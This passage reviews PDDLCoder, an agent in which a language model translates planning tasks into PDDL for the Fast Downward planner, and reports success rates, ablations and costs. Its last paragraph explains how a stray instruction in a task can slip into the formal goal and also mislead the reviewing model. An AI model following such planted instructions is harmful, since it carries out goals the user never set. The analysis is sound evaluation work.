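### Handing the search to a planner

A language model can also leave the planning to a classical planner and only translate the task into a formal language. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that does this in PDDL, the standard language for planning tasks. The agent writes the rules and the starting situation, checks the syntax and runs the planner Fast Downward. Another model compares the resulting plan with the original English description, and the agent corrects its files if something is wrong.

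With DeepSeek v4 Flash, PDDLCoder solved 89.6% of 106 problems, including the one with the most objects. The same model solved 74.5% when it reasoned in writing and wrote the plan itself. This direct method produced no valid plans for problems with more than 100 objects, because the model left out necessary actions or declined to write a plan. Another direct method, in which the model checks and revises its own plan, had no such cut-off but solved only 69.8% overall.

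These results don't show that PDDLCoder copes better with irrelevant objects. Laule and colleagues added no distractors and used the number of objects as a rough measure of problem complexity. PDDLCoder solved 16 more problems than direct planning, but 14 of those were about scheduling satellites. In the domain where a robot sorts rings on pegs, direct planning solved one more problem than PDDLCoder. Each method had one attempt per problem.

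The checks seem to matter more than the translation. Without the model that reviews the plan, PDDLCoder's success fell to 68.9%, below that of direct planning. It often left out the rule that a ring underneath another ring can't move. Leaving out a relevant rule is a different mistake from using an irrelevant one, and the planner can't detect the omission because it uses only the files.

PDDLCoder also uses about 70 times as many input tokens as direct planning and more than four times as many output tokens. It needs a capable model. It solved 53% of the problems with gpt-oss-120b but none with Llama 4 Scout, where most failures were due to syntax errors in the formal files.

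For irrelevant objects, translation has an advantage over pruning because the model doesn't have to decide which objects matter. It can copy every ball in the room into the formal task, and the planner will still find a plan. The model can miss a ball while copying, though, especially when the list is long. Extra objects can also slow the planner, so a very cluttered task may still need pruning.

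Translation offers less protection against stray instructions. If the model adds the note "go to the grey ball" to the formal goal, the planner will produce a valid plan that visits both the grey ball and the intended one. A model that reviews the plan might flag the extra trip, but it could make the same mistake if it reads the same note.
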